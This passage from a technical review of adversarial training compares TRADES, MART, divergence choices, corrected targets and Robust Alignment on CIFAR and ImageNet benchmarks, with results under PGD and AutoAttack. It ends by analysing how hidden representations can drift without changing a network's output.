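The gains in robust accuracy shrink quickly as the weight increases. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 18.15 points of robust accuracy and lowered clean accuracy by 4.30 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 added only 5.96 points and lowered clean accuracy by another 5.29. On MNIST, with perturbations limited to 0.1 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the same range of weights increased robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65%, while clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to MNIST being an easier task.

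On WRN-34-10, the wide residual network that Mądry and colleagues had used, TRADES with a weight of 6 had 84.92% clean accuracy and 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.30% and 47.04% for standard adversarial training. Its natural error was 2.38 points higher, but its measured boundary error was 11.95 points lower. With a weight of 1, TRADES had higher clean and robust accuracy than standard adversarial training, at 88.64% and 49.14%.

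Increasing the number of PGD steps from 20 to 1,000 lowered the weight-6 network's robust accuracy only from 56.61% to 56.43%, whereas more steps had caused the collapse that discredited logit pairing. Black-box attacks were weaker than white-box attacks. When Zhang and colleagues applied perturbations created on other networks to a TRADES network, its accuracy was 87.60% for perturbations from an ordinarily trained network and 70.14% for those from an adversarially trained one. A TRADES entry also won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions, in which attackers could see only the predicted labels. Fooling it required an average perturbation 11.41% larger than fooling the runner-up.

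Croce and Hein later measured the weight-6 network's robust accuracy at 53.08% under AutoAttack, so the original evaluation had overstated it by about 3.5 points. The network still kept most of its advantage over standard adversarial training, which scored 44.04%.

### Training runs that overstate robustness

Weaker attacks overestimate the robustness of some TRADES networks by much more. In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 repeatedly with the same settings and different random seeds. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, one network had 24.41% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 20.27% under AutoAttack, which is a stronger test. Another network's accuracy was higher under PGD, at 28.72%, but about half as high under AutoAttack, at 10.42%.

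The difference came mainly from Square Attack, the black-box random search in AutoAttack. It reduced the second network's accuracy to 12.15%, well below the PGD result. A black-box attack that beats a white-box attack is a standard sign of gradient masking. Li and colleagues classified a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least 8 points higher than under Square Attack. The table gives the number of unstable runs with a learning rate of 0.1.

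| Weight | CIFAR-100, batch 128 | CIFAR-100, batch 256 | CIFAR-100, batch 512 | CIFAR-10, batch 256 | Tiny ImageNet, batch 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| 6 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

Low weights, small batches, many classes and high learning rates made instability more common. With a weight of 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05, but none were at 0.01. Gradually lowering the learning rate during training did not always help. With a weight of 1, all three CIFAR-100 runs that did this were unstable, and their average accuracy was 28.80% under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

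These results are consistent with the 2019 figures for CIFAR-10 at a weight of 6, which AutoAttack broadly confirmed, but they make PGD a poor basis for choosing among TRADES networks. Researchers often save the version of a network with the highest PGD accuracy on validation images, and this rule favours a version whose training has led PGD to overestimate its robustness.

To find out when the problem begins, Li and colleagues tracked a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC). For a perturbed input x' and the attacker's loss ℓ, it is

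FOSC(x') = max over z in the ball of ⟨z − x', ∇ℓ(x')⟩.

The angle brackets denote the inner product. FOSC estimates how much further the loss could rise within the ball if the gradient stayed constant. A value of zero means that, to first order, no move within the ball would raise the loss further, while a high value means that the search has not converged.

In unstable runs, FOSC rose sharply, and the gradients at successive attack steps pointed in less similar directions. Plots showed a jagged loss surface around the inputs. In some epochs, the network classified the perturbed training images more accurately than the clean ones, so the search was making images easier to classify. The gradient of the matching term increased suddenly as the first signs of instability appeared, while the gradient of the label loss stayed fairly steady.

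Li and colleagues tested the role of the search by keeping the TRADES loss but choosing x' with ordinary PGD on the label loss. This removed almost all the instability. Average accuracy under AutoAttack was 19.98%, about the same as in stable TRADES runs (20.09%), but clean accuracy fell from 53.42% to 50.26%. Maximising the disagreement therefore contributed to the masking in these experiments. Masking can also have other causes, since logit pairing produced it with a search that maximised the label loss.

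Some networks recovered without intervention. After a difficult batch, a large weight update briefly lowered clean training accuracy, and FOSC fell almost to zero. Li and colleagues based their remedy on this observation. They check FOSC after every epoch and, if it exceeds a threshold, add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch. They do not save any version of the network whose FOSC is above the threshold.

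With the seeds that had produced unstable runs, the remedy increased average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%. The gap between PGD and AutoAttack accuracy shrank from 14.7 to 4.5 points, close to the 4.3 points of stable runs. Adversarial weight perturbation, an existing technique that trains networks to tolerate small changes in their weights, did not prevent instability in any of the 20 runs that used it, ten at a weight of 1 and ten at a weight of 3.

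### Leading robust accuracies

The best CIFAR-10 results have come from using the same loss with far more data and computation. In robust self-training, Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary network, used it to label 500,000 additional images, and then trained a robust network on both the original and the newly labeled images. This increased TRADES's robust accuracy under 20-step PGD from 55.4% to 63.1% and its clean accuracy from 84.0% to 89.7%.

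Standard adversarial training gained even more robust accuracy from the extra images than TRADES did, rising from 45.8% to 58.5%, and reached 91.8% clean accuracy. This reduced TRADES's advantage in robust accuracy from 9.6 to 4.6 points. The ordinary network's labels were important too. A method that used the extra images only to match outputs had 56.5% robust accuracy and 83.2% clean accuracy, little different from TRADES without the images.

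Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, took this approach much further. They trained a larger wide residual network, WRN-94-16, on 500 million samples, with seven synthetic images for every real one. They used the TRADES loss with a weight of 5 and a 10-step search. Clean accuracy was 93.68%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%, about 20 points higher than the 2019 TRADES network's. Because the loss had hardly changed, most of that improvement must come from the data, the size of the network and other training choices.

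*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) achieved a further gain by altering the finished network. It inserted an extra operation before each activation function, the non-linear step within a layer. The operation calculates each channel's mean and standard deviation over the training set, then replaces values close to the mean with the mean and leaves other values unchanged. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. Applied to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, it increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.68% to 93.63%.

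The extra 1.57 points are less certain than the 73.71% because the operation masks gradients, as Amini and colleagues acknowledge. Its output is constant near the mean, so its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues also report that robustness improved against black-box attacks and that an attack designed for the method removed only a small part of the gain. The operation did not make ordinarily trained networks robust, so it depends on earlier adversarial training.

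These 2024 networks still led in publications from 2026. Amini and colleagues' result is the highest on CIFAR-10 in Bunzel's analysis of the leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network first on RobustBench. Both use weights trained with the TRADES loss.

The leading ImageNet result doesn't similarly support output matching. Amini and colleagues applied their operation to Swin-L, a large image transformer that another group had adversarially trained. Its accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 59.56% to 62.12%, with 78.86% on clean images. The ImageNet threat model allows changes of 4/255, half the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two records are not directly comparable. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) describes Swin-L's training as three-step PGD with that limit. This description fits standard adversarial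 training as well as TRADES, so the result can't be credited to a matching term.

More computation alone is unlikely to close the remaining gap on CIFAR-10. Bartoldson and colleagues used hundreds of training runs to predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. They estimate that approaching this limit would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs of the kind available in 2024.

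Part of the limit comes from the threat model itself. Three members of the research team examined the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the leading network. The three averaged 90.46% accuracy over the full test set, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. Using their judgments and answers from the language model GPT-4, the team classified 727 of the altered images as invalid because the original label no longer fitted. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed an object from another class. The estimate is rough because only three people took part, but it supports a limited version of the interval example. For about 7% of the test images, a perturbation of at most 8/255 changed or obscured what people saw. If the training search produces such an image, the matching term still pulls the network's output towards its prediction for the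 original.

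## What the perturbed input should be matched to

Output matching uses the network's prediction on the clean input as the target for its prediction on the perturbed one. When the clean prediction is wrong, the matching term trains the network to make the same mistake on the perturbed input.

Suppose the network returns (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) on a clean input x, with the true class first, and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on a perturbed copy x'. It misclassifies x but classifies x' correctly. The gradient of KL(clean||perturbed) with respect to the logits of x' is the perturbed output minus the clean output, or (0.2, −0.2, 0). Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it lowers the true class's score on x' and raises the wrong class's score. TRADES can select such an x' because it searches for disagreement between the two outputs rather than a high label loss.

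A search on the label loss is more likely to return a point such as (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The matching term then raises the true-class probability on x', but only to 0.3. Cross-entropy with the true label would keep raising it towards 1. At this point, the cross-entropy gradient on the true-class logit is also larger, 0.9 compared with 0.2 for the matching term.

In TRADES, the label loss also acts on the clean input, so the target improves as the clean prediction improves. But some training inputs stay misclassified for a long time, and several later methods treat them differently.

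### MART and misclassified inputs

The best known of these methods is misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART). Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, based on an experiment with CIFAR-10. They used standard adversarial training to train an eight-layer network, which classified 87% of the clean training images correctly. They then took the misclassified 13% and an equal number of correctly classified images, and retrained the network, changing the treatment of one set at a time. The table shows the effect on robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

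| Change during training | Applied to misclassified images | Applied to correctly classified images |
|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | Large fall | Slight fall |
| FGSM instead of 10-step PGD | Almost no effect | Some loss |
| Added KL matching term | Clear gain | Smaller gain |

The loss applied to misclassified images therefore mattered much more than the strength of the attack on them, which made little difference. The experiment does not separate the wrong prediction from other differences between the two sets. Misclassified images are probably harder in general, and difficulty alone could explain part of the effect.

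MART's derivation starts by counting one error for each clean input x whose perturbed version x' the network misclassifies. If the network misclassifies x itself, the derivation counts another error when the predictions on x and x' differ. For a correctly classified x, this second count would only repeat the first, because the two predictions differ exactly when the prediction on x' is wrong.

If the network misclassifies x, an exact search can always find an error, because x itself lies in the ball. Until the network learns to classify x correctly, training can reduce only the extra count, by making the prediction stable. Wang, Zou and colleagues accept this because classifying every point in the ball correctly may be too hard for a network that still misclassifies x.

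Replacing the counts with smooth functions gives the loss

loss = BCE(p(x'), y) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x)||p(x')).

BCE stands for boosted cross-entropy:

BCE(p(x'), y) = −log p_y(x') − log(1 − max over k ≠ y of p_k(x')).

MART adds a penalty on the most probable wrong class to the ordinary cross-entropy, which widens the gap between that class and the true one. The factor 1 − p_y(x) replaces a 0-or-1 indicator of whether the network misclassifies x. It is close to 1 when the network gives the true class a low probability and close to 0 when the network is confident and correct. MART finds x' by running PGD on the ordinary cross-entropy.

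In the three-class example from the first section, the outputs are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) on x and (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) on x'. The boosted cross-entropy is −log 0.50 − log 0.60 = 0.693 + 0.511 = 1.204. The KL divergence is 0.194 and its factor is 0.20, so at λ = 6 the matching term adds 6 × 0.20 × 0.194 = 0.233. Matching contributes about a sixth of the total, 1.44. In the KL version of TRADES, the total is similar, 1.39, but matching contributes more than four fifths of it.

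MART still matches the perturbed output to the clean output when the clean output is wrong. With a clean output of (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), the factor is 0.7, so matching is 3.5 times as strong as in the correctly classified example. Unlike TRADES, MART also applies the label loss to x'. If the perturbed output is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), the boosted cross-entropy pushes the true-class logit of x' up with a gradient of 0.83 and the matching term pushes it down with a gradient of 0.84, so the two almost cancel. TRADES would push the logit down with a gradient of 1.2.

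*A3T* (2022) criticises MART for giving the network conflicting targets around a misclassified input. The label loss trains it on the true class, while the matching term trains it on the wrongly predicted class. *A3T* attributes misclassifications to nearby training examples from other classes. As an alternative to MART, it creates points with a lower loss around misclassified inputs, so that these inputs distort the decision boundary less.

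### MART under AutoAttack

In the original MART experiments on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, Wang, Zou and colleagues measured 55.57% accuracy for MART under 20-step PGD, compared with 50.25% for TRADES and 47.55% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was 83.07%, 82.90% and 84.44% respectively. Robust accuracy fell when they removed the KL term or the factor 1 − p_y(x), or replaced the boosted cross-entropy with ordinary cross-entropy. With 500,000 extra unlabelled images and a wide residual network, MART had 65.04% accuracy under PGD, compared with 63.10% for robust self-training with the TRADES loss, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 86.30% against 89.70%.

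In three checks for gradient masking, PGD was more successful than FGSM, white-box attacks were more successful than black-box attacks, and the gradient-free attack SPSA did no better than PGD. None of these results indicated masking, but the checks can miss it, as the SPSA results for logit squeezing showed.

*Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) retrained the three methods and also tested them with AutoAttack. The table gives its CIFAR-10 results, averaged over three runs.

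| Network | Method | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Standard adversarial training | 82.92% | 51.81% | 46.74% |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 79.67% | 52.14% | 47.62% |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 77.93% | 53.61% | 46.70% |
| WRN-28-10 | Standard adversarial training | 87.49% | 55.81% | 50.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 85.35% | 57.15% | 51.88% |
| WRN-28-10 | MART | 82.78% | 58.47% | 50.89% |

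MART has the highest accuracy of the three under PGD and the lowest under AutoAttack, although its AutoAttack gap to standard adversarial training is well within the variation between runs. On ResNet-18, MART's accuracy falls by 6.91 points from PGD to AutoAttack, compared with 4.52 for TRADES. MART also lost its lead over TRADES under the C&W attack, which targets the gap between the true class's score and the highest score among the other classes. Wang, Zou and colleagues measured 54.87% for MART and 48.29% for TRADES, but the retrained networks reached 48.66% and 49.33%.

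MART did better on problems with more classes. With WRN-28-10 on Tiny ImageNet, its accuracy under AutoAttack was 21.07%, about a point above both alternatives. On CIFAR-100 it led TRADES by 0.26 points, which is less than the variation between runs. Wang, Ye and colleagues saved the version of each network with the highest PGD accuracy, which can work against a method whose PGD results are inflated. MART's clean accuracy was the lowest in all six comparisons with these two methods, by 1.7 to 7.1 points. This is probably because its label loss acts only on x', so the label affects the clean output only through the factor 1 − p_y(x).

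### The choice of divergence

The measure of disagreement affects training even when the target is correct. KL(clean||perturbed) weights each class by its clean probability, so it is large when the perturbed output gives low probability to a class that was likely on x. KL(perturbed||clean) is large when the perturbed output gives high probability to a class that was unlikely on x.

Several alternatives are symmetric. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares each output with their average m:

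JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m).

The squared error is Σ_i (p_i − q_i)². The Fisher–Rao distance measures the shortest path between two distributions when the local curvature of the KL divergence defines length. For class probabilities it is

d(p, q) = 2 arccos(Σ_i √(p_i q_i)),

which is 0 for equal distributions and at most π.

The table compares these measures for a clean output of (0.80, 0.15, 0.05). In the moderate case the perturbed output is (0.50, 0.40, 0.10), and in the severe case it is (0.01, 0.94, 0.05). "Push" is the size of the gradient that raises the true-class logit on x'.

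| Measure | Moderate: value | Moderate: push | Severe: value | Severe: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(clean‖perturbed) | 0.194 | 0.300 | 3.230 | 0.790 |
| KL(perturbed‖clean) | 0.227 | 0.348 | 1.681 | 0.061 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.051 | 0.077 | 0.413 | 0.021 |
| Squared error | 0.155 | 0.255 | 1.248 | 0.030 |
| Fisher–Rao | 0.647 | 0.498 | 2.060 | 0.098 |

Only KL(clean||perturbed) has a larger gradient in the severe case. The others have larger values there but smaller gradients, because the softmax is nearly flat when a class has a probability close to zero. Changing the weight β rescales a whole row, so it doesn't change this pattern.

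KL's large gradients on severe failures help the network recover from them, but they also concentrate training on inputs that the network may be unable to fit. Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) note in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the logarithm in KL may focus the gradients on examples the network has not yet learned.

### The gradient through the clean output

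The matching term depends on two outputs, and training can change either. A stop-gradient operation treats the clean output as a constant, so the term moves only the perturbed output towards it. Without the stop-gradient, the term moves the two outputs towards each other.

The difference can be large for a misclassified input. Suppose the first class is correct, the clean output is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and the perturbed output is (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). The label loss raises the true-class logit of x with a gradient of 0.70, while the matching term lowers it with a gradient of 0.28, or 1.69 at a weight of 6. TRADES therefore pushes the clean output further from the true class, whereas a version with stop-gradient would still move it closer. This calculation treats the logits as free to move independently, although x and x' share all the network's weights. If the perturbed output is instead (0.5, 0.4,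 0.1), the matching gradient through the clean output helps to correct x, and stop-gradient removes that help.

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, split the KL divergence into two parts that account for these two gradients. Let z and z' be the logits of x and x', and p and q the corresponding outputs. The gradient of KL(p||q) with respect to the perturbed logit z'_i is q_i − p_i, the same as for a cross-entropy with the clean output as a soft label (one that spreads probability over several classes).

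The gradient with respect to the clean logit z_i is

Σ_j p_i p_j [(z_i − z_j) − (z'_i − z'_j)].

The bracket compares the gap between two classes on x with the gap between the same classes on x'. The same gradient comes from the weighted squared error

¼ Σ_i Σ_j w_ij [(z_i − z_j) − (z'_i − z'_j)]², with w_ij = p_i p_j,

if training holds the weights w_ij and the perturbed logits fixed. The KL divergence therefore trains the network in the same way as the sum of a soft-label cross-entropy, which acts on x', and a weighted squared error, which acts on x.

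Stopping the gradient through the clean output removes the squared error altogether. *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* describes this effect in knowledge distillation, where a student network learns from a teacher whose outputs stay fixed. It proposes letting the squared error send gradients through the other output as well, so that the loss still compares class gaps when the target is constant.

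The weights w_ij also come from the network's prediction on a single input, so if that prediction is wrong, they emphasise the wrong pairs of classes. Cui and colleagues therefore add information computed across each class. They tested the resulting loss, Improved KL, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and reported state-of-the-art results. The analysis does not settle whether a stop-gradient is better overall. A stop-gradient protects the clean output from a bad perturbed output, but it also discards half of what the KL term does.

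### Many classes

Wu, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) found in *THAT* that training with TRADES on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, was unstable and did not converge. They attributed this to the KL divergence, which sums over all classes, including the nearly 1,000 that have tiny probabilities in a typical output. They argued that these tiny probabilities account for most of the sum, even though they rarely affect the predicted class, and that small values of q_i in the denominator make the loss most sensitive to unlikely classes.

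Whether this happens depends on the total probability of the unlikely classes. Suppose two leading classes have probabilities 0.60 and 0.30 on x and swap them on x'. The other 998 classes share 0.10 equally on x. On x', the probability of each class in half of this group falls to a tenth of its value on x, and that of each remaining class rises to 1.9 times its value. The unlikely classes then contribute 0.083 of 0.291 nats, or 29%. If the two leaders have only 0.40 and 0.20, and the other classes share 0.40, the unlikely classes contribute 71%.

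The sensitivity argument is weaker. The derivative of KL(p||q) with respect to q_i is −p_i/q_i, which can be very large, but training changes q_i through the logits. The gradient with respect to a perturbed logit is q_i − p_i, which is tiny when both probabilities are tiny. Many small gradients can still add up, so the argument applies mainly to networks that spread their probability widely.

THAT replaces the KL term with a loss on hidden features and applies the label loss to x'. Under a targeted 1,000-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 16/255, a 152-layer residual network trained with THAT had 44.22% accuracy, compared with 42.14% for standard adversarial training. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 60.38% compared with 57.61%. This comparison does not test the complaint about KL, since the baseline had no KL term.

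### Corrected targets

Another approach keeps the matching term but replaces the clean output with a better target, the output at an inverse adversary. This is a point in the ball with a lower label loss, found by running the attack in reverse. Suppose the first class is the true one, the clean output is (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and the output at the inverse adversary is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The matching term then pulls the output at x' towards the true class. The method needs a label and a second search for each input. Its target can also be overconfident, since the reverse search raises the true-class probability even when the image is ambiguous.

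The target can also be an average of past predictions or the output of a separate network. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions on each adversarial example and penalises departures from it, which discourages overconfidence. A teacher network, whose weights are an average of the student's past weights, can supply the clean prediction instead. Annealing self-distillation rectification (ADR) generates soft labels to guide training. *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) introduced a method that matches two perturbed inputs to each other. It augments an image in two ways, for example by cropping, attacks both versions and penalises the JS divergence between the outputs.

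Wang, Ye and colleagues compiled results for several of these methods on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18. They trained the networks in the first three rows themselves and took the other two rows from published papers, whose training recipes often include additional techniques.

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| TRADES | 55.39% | 24.51% |
| Two matched adversarial examples | 58.53% | 25.39% |
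| Temporal ensembling | 56.45% | 26.30% |
| ADR | 56.54% | 26.42% |

Models trained on the soft targets score 1.3 to 1.4 points higher under AutoAttack than models trained with standard adversarial training, with almost the same clean accuracy. Differences in the training recipes could explain part of this gap. In a controlled comparison, matching two adversarial examples raised accuracy by 0.37 points under AutoAttack and 1.97 points on clean images. On CIFAR-10, the same method gained 0.98 points under AutoAttack with ResNet-18 but lost 0.13 with WRN-28-10.

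According to Wang, Ye and colleagues, most consistency methods mainly reduce robust overfitting, in which accuracy under attack falls late in training while the training loss keeps improving. These methods raise robust accuracy only slightly when networks are compared at their best checkpoints, and they often lower clean accuracy. Saving an earlier checkpoint of an ordinary robust network can therefore provide much of the same benefit.

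### Should predictions be constant inside the ball?

All these targets share the assumption that the right output on x' is close to the right output on x. Pang and colleagues call this local invariance and object to it. They propose local equivariance instead, under which the output at every point should equal the true class probabilities there.

Let p_d be the true class probabilities and p_θ the network's output. For a measure of difference D, the two robust errors are

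R_invariant = E [max over x' in the ball of D(p_d(x), p_θ(x'))],

R_SCORE = E [max over x' in the ball of D(p_d(x'), p_θ(x'))].

SCORE stands for self-consistent robust error. The two formulas differ only in whether the true probabilities come from x or from x'.

Consider two equally common inputs, a and b, each inside the other's ball. The true probability of class one is 0.9 at a and 0.6 at b. Let D be the absolute difference between the true probability and the network's output. A network that returns the true probabilities has R_invariant = 0.3, because at each input the worst neighbour's output is 0.3 from the true probability. A network that returns 0.75 at both inputs is less accurate but has a better R_invariant of 0.15. Under SCORE, the first network has an error of 0 and the second has an error of 0.15.

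Output matching also gives the constant output a lower loss than the true probabilities. If the label term compares p_θ(x) with p_d(x) and the matching weight is 6, the true probabilities have a loss of 6 × 0.3 = 1.8 and the constant output has a loss of 0.15. Pang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any distance metric D and any weight β ≥ 1, the TRADES-style error lies between R_invariant and (1 + 2β) times R_invariant.

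Nobody can minimise SCORE directly on real images because the true probabilities at x' are unknown. Pang and colleagues instead bound it. If D is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality, then

|R_invariant − C| ≤ R_SCORE ≤ R_invariant + C,

where C is the average, over inputs, of the largest change in the true probabilities within the ball. The upper bound follows from going from p_d(x') to p_θ(x') by way of p_d(x). In the example, C is 0.3.

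The upper bound justifies minimising R_invariant early in training. Once R_invariant falls below C, however, reducing it further raises the lower bound on SCORE, which is a reason to stop. In a one-dimensional simulation with C ≈ 0.12, SCORE fell for about 100 training steps and then rose while R_invariant continued to fall. Pang and colleagues suggest this as a possible but inconclusive explanation of robust overfitting. C is unknown for real images, so the bound can't be used to decide when to stop.

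KL is not a distance metric, so the bounds do not cover it. Plain distances worked poorly in the paper's experiments. Squared distances worked better, and a further theorem extends the bounds to them and to the JS divergence, whose square root is a metric. In practice, the paper therefore changes only the loss, replacing KL with the squared error and keeping the clean target. It reports that this change improved leading methods under AutoAttack and, with one million generated images, produced top-ranking CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 results on RobustBench. Because training still compares the output at x' with a target from x, these results support the squared error more directly than they support equivariance.

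*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) takes the objection further. If the network must give the same label throughout each ball, and overlapping balls connect the whole input space, then it must give every input the same label, which would make its predictions consistent but useless.

Defenders of local invariance reply that the balls only need to cover real data. Wang, Ye and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, who found that images from different classes in common datasets are usually more than 2ε apart. At that distance, the balls around them do not overlap, so a classifier can be constant within each ball and still be accurate. If the labels are also unambiguous throughout each ball, C is zero and the two robust errors are equal.

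Raghunathan and colleagues give a related reply using a linear model. In their analysis, robust self-training requires predictions to stay the same under allowed changes to both labelled and unlabelled inputs. The resulting model's robust error equals its standard error, which is no higher than the ordinary model's. Requiring invariance therefore does not reduce accuracy, provided that the allowed changes leave the true answer unchanged.

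That condition holds for most CIFAR-10 images, but not for the roughly 7% whose altered versions failed the human check of the leading TRADES network.

### Robust Alignment

Wang, Ye and colleagues relax the requirement that hidden representations stay the same when the input is perturbed. They argue that the label can remain stable even if the hidden representation, which they call "perception", changes. In their view, ordinary adversarial training forces different inputs into similar representations and complicates the decision boundary.

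Their evidence comes from boundary samples, which they define as training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the usual perturbation limit. Reducing the perturbation of these images to that tenth, or to zero, barely changed robust accuracy, and a suitable reduced perturbation improved clean accuracy. The same reduction for the other correctly classified images greatly reduced robustness. This suggests that full perturbations near the boundary reduce clean accuracy without adding much protection, but it does not by itself show that hidden representations are the reason.

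Robust Alignment is the condition that, for every layer l and every μ from 0 to 1,

h_l(x + μ(x' − x)) − h_l(x) = μ [h_l(x') − h_l(x)].

Halfway from x to x', the representation should have made half of its total change. This condition restricts the path the representation takes but not how far it moves. A representation that does not move satisfies it, and so does one that moves a long way in a straight line.

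The training method, Robust Alignment adversarial training (RAAT), does not impose this condition on the hidden layers. It uses the smaller perturbation for boundary samples and adds a matching term on the outputs:

1. Augment the image in two ways to obtain x_1 and x_2, and attack both to obtain x_1' and x_2'.
2. Draw a mixing weight b between 0 and 1 and blend the attacked images into b x_1' + (1 − b) x_2'.
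3. Blend the two clean outputs with the same weight.
4. Penalise the JS divergence between the output on the blended image and the blended clean output.

If the clean outputs are (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and b is 0.5, the target is (0.70, 0.225, 0.075). RAAT applies this term only when the network classifies the clean image correctly, which avoids the wrong target in the opening example. MART instead matches most strongly when the clean prediction is wrong. A variant, RAAT++, includes both terms.

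Wang, Ye and colleagues find that, in the limit of very small perturbations, the matching term penalises the second and higher derivatives of the output but not the first. The network may therefore change its output quickly along the path between the two augmented images, as long as the change is close to linear.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, RAAT had 83.69% clean accuracy and 47.94% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.77 and 1.20 points higher than standard adversarial training. It beat matching two adversarial examples by only 0.27 and 0.22 points, about as much as results vary between runs. With WRN-28-10, TRADES was slightly more accurate than RAAT under AutoAttack (51.88% against 51.76%), but RAAT's clean accuracy was 2.19 points higher. Adding RAAT to ReBAT, a stronger existing method that averages weights during training, raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy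 from 50.72% to 51.65%.

The combined method's gains are small but fairly consistent, and both the reduced perturbations and the matching term contributed in separate tests. The link to hidden representations is less certain, because the loss constrains only outputs and the reported results are accuracies. A network could benefit from the smoother output targets without satisfying the alignment condition in any earlier layer.

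## What equal outputs imply about hidden layers

The output-matching losses described so far compare only the network's final predictions. They affect the hidden layers indirectly, through whatever those layers contribute to the predictions. To see what this leaves open, split the network after some layer l. The layers up to l form a hidden map h, and the remaining layers form a reader g, so that

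p(x) = g(h(x)).

Other classifiers can also use the same hidden layer, such as a classifier for a different task or a probe, which is a small classifier that researchers train to extract one property from the layer. Representational drift is the distance ‖h(x') − h(x)‖ between the hidden representations of the perturbed and clean inputs. Equal outputs, g(h(x')) = g(h(x)), rule out only drift that changes the value of g, so any other drift can be arbitrarily large.

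### Drift that does not reach the output

Drift can survive even in the last layer, where the representation is the logit vector and only the softmax follows. The logits (5, 3, 1) and (2, 0, −2) both produce the output distribution (0.867, 0.117, 0.016), because each logit in the second vector is 3 lower. The two vectors are 3√3 ≈ 5.2 apart. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that softmax probabilities change by at most half as much as the logits. A small drift in the logits therefore guarantees a small change in the output, but the example shows that a small change in the output doesn't guarantee a small drift in the logits.

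In earlier layers, the reader's output can be unaffected by changes along whole directions. Let h(x) = (2, 0) and h(x') = (2, 5), and let the reader return the first coordinate. The output is 2 for both inputs, although the drift is 5. A second reader, which subtracts the second coordinate from the first, returns 2 on the clean input and −3 on the perturbed one. If each reader predicts a class from the sign of its output, the drift changes only the second reader's prediction.

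Kovalev and Manocha (2026), in *Quieter Than the Room*, give the general rule for a linear score w·e + b, where e is the representation. A change from e to e' alters the score by w·(e' − e), so a change orthogonal to w has no effect, whatever its length. If a classifier's linear layer turns 512 hidden values into ten logits, at most ten directions affect the logits, and at most nine affect the softmax output. That leaves at least 503 directions in which the representation can move without changing the output. A drift in a random direction would have, on average, less than 2% of its squared length in the directions that affect the output. However, an attack on the output is not random and favours those directions.

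Nonlinear layers hide further changes. The common activation function ReLU returns max(0, a), so it turns both −1 and −4 into 0.

Kovalev and Manocha also found large drift with little effect in practice, though with everyday noise instead of attacks. They added sounds such as bells and breaking glass to recordings, either during speech or in the pauses, and passed the recordings through eight speech encoders. With quiet to moderate sounds, noise in the pauses usually caused more drift, but noise during speech usually harmed speech recognition, speaker verification and intent recognition more. In one comparison, sounds that were active most of the time raised the word error rate by 5.6 points when added during speech and by 0.5 points when added in pauses.

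Orthogonal drift could explain this mismatch, but Kovalev and Manocha did not test how the drift aligned with the classifiers' weights. When the noise covered the whole recording, though, sounds that caused more drift generally did more harm, with average rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.88.

Language models allow less hidden drift in the last layer because they have far more outputs than hidden values. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and its final representation has far fewer dimensions. In the setup of Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, the model gives token i the score f(x)·g_i, where f(x) is the final representation and g_i is a vector for that token. It follows that

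log p_i(x) − log p_0(x) = f(x)·(g_i − g_0),

where token 0 is any fixed reference token. If the differences g_i − g_0 span the whole representation space, these numbers determine f(x) completely. Two inputs with exactly the same output distribution then have the same final representation, although their earlier representations can still differ.

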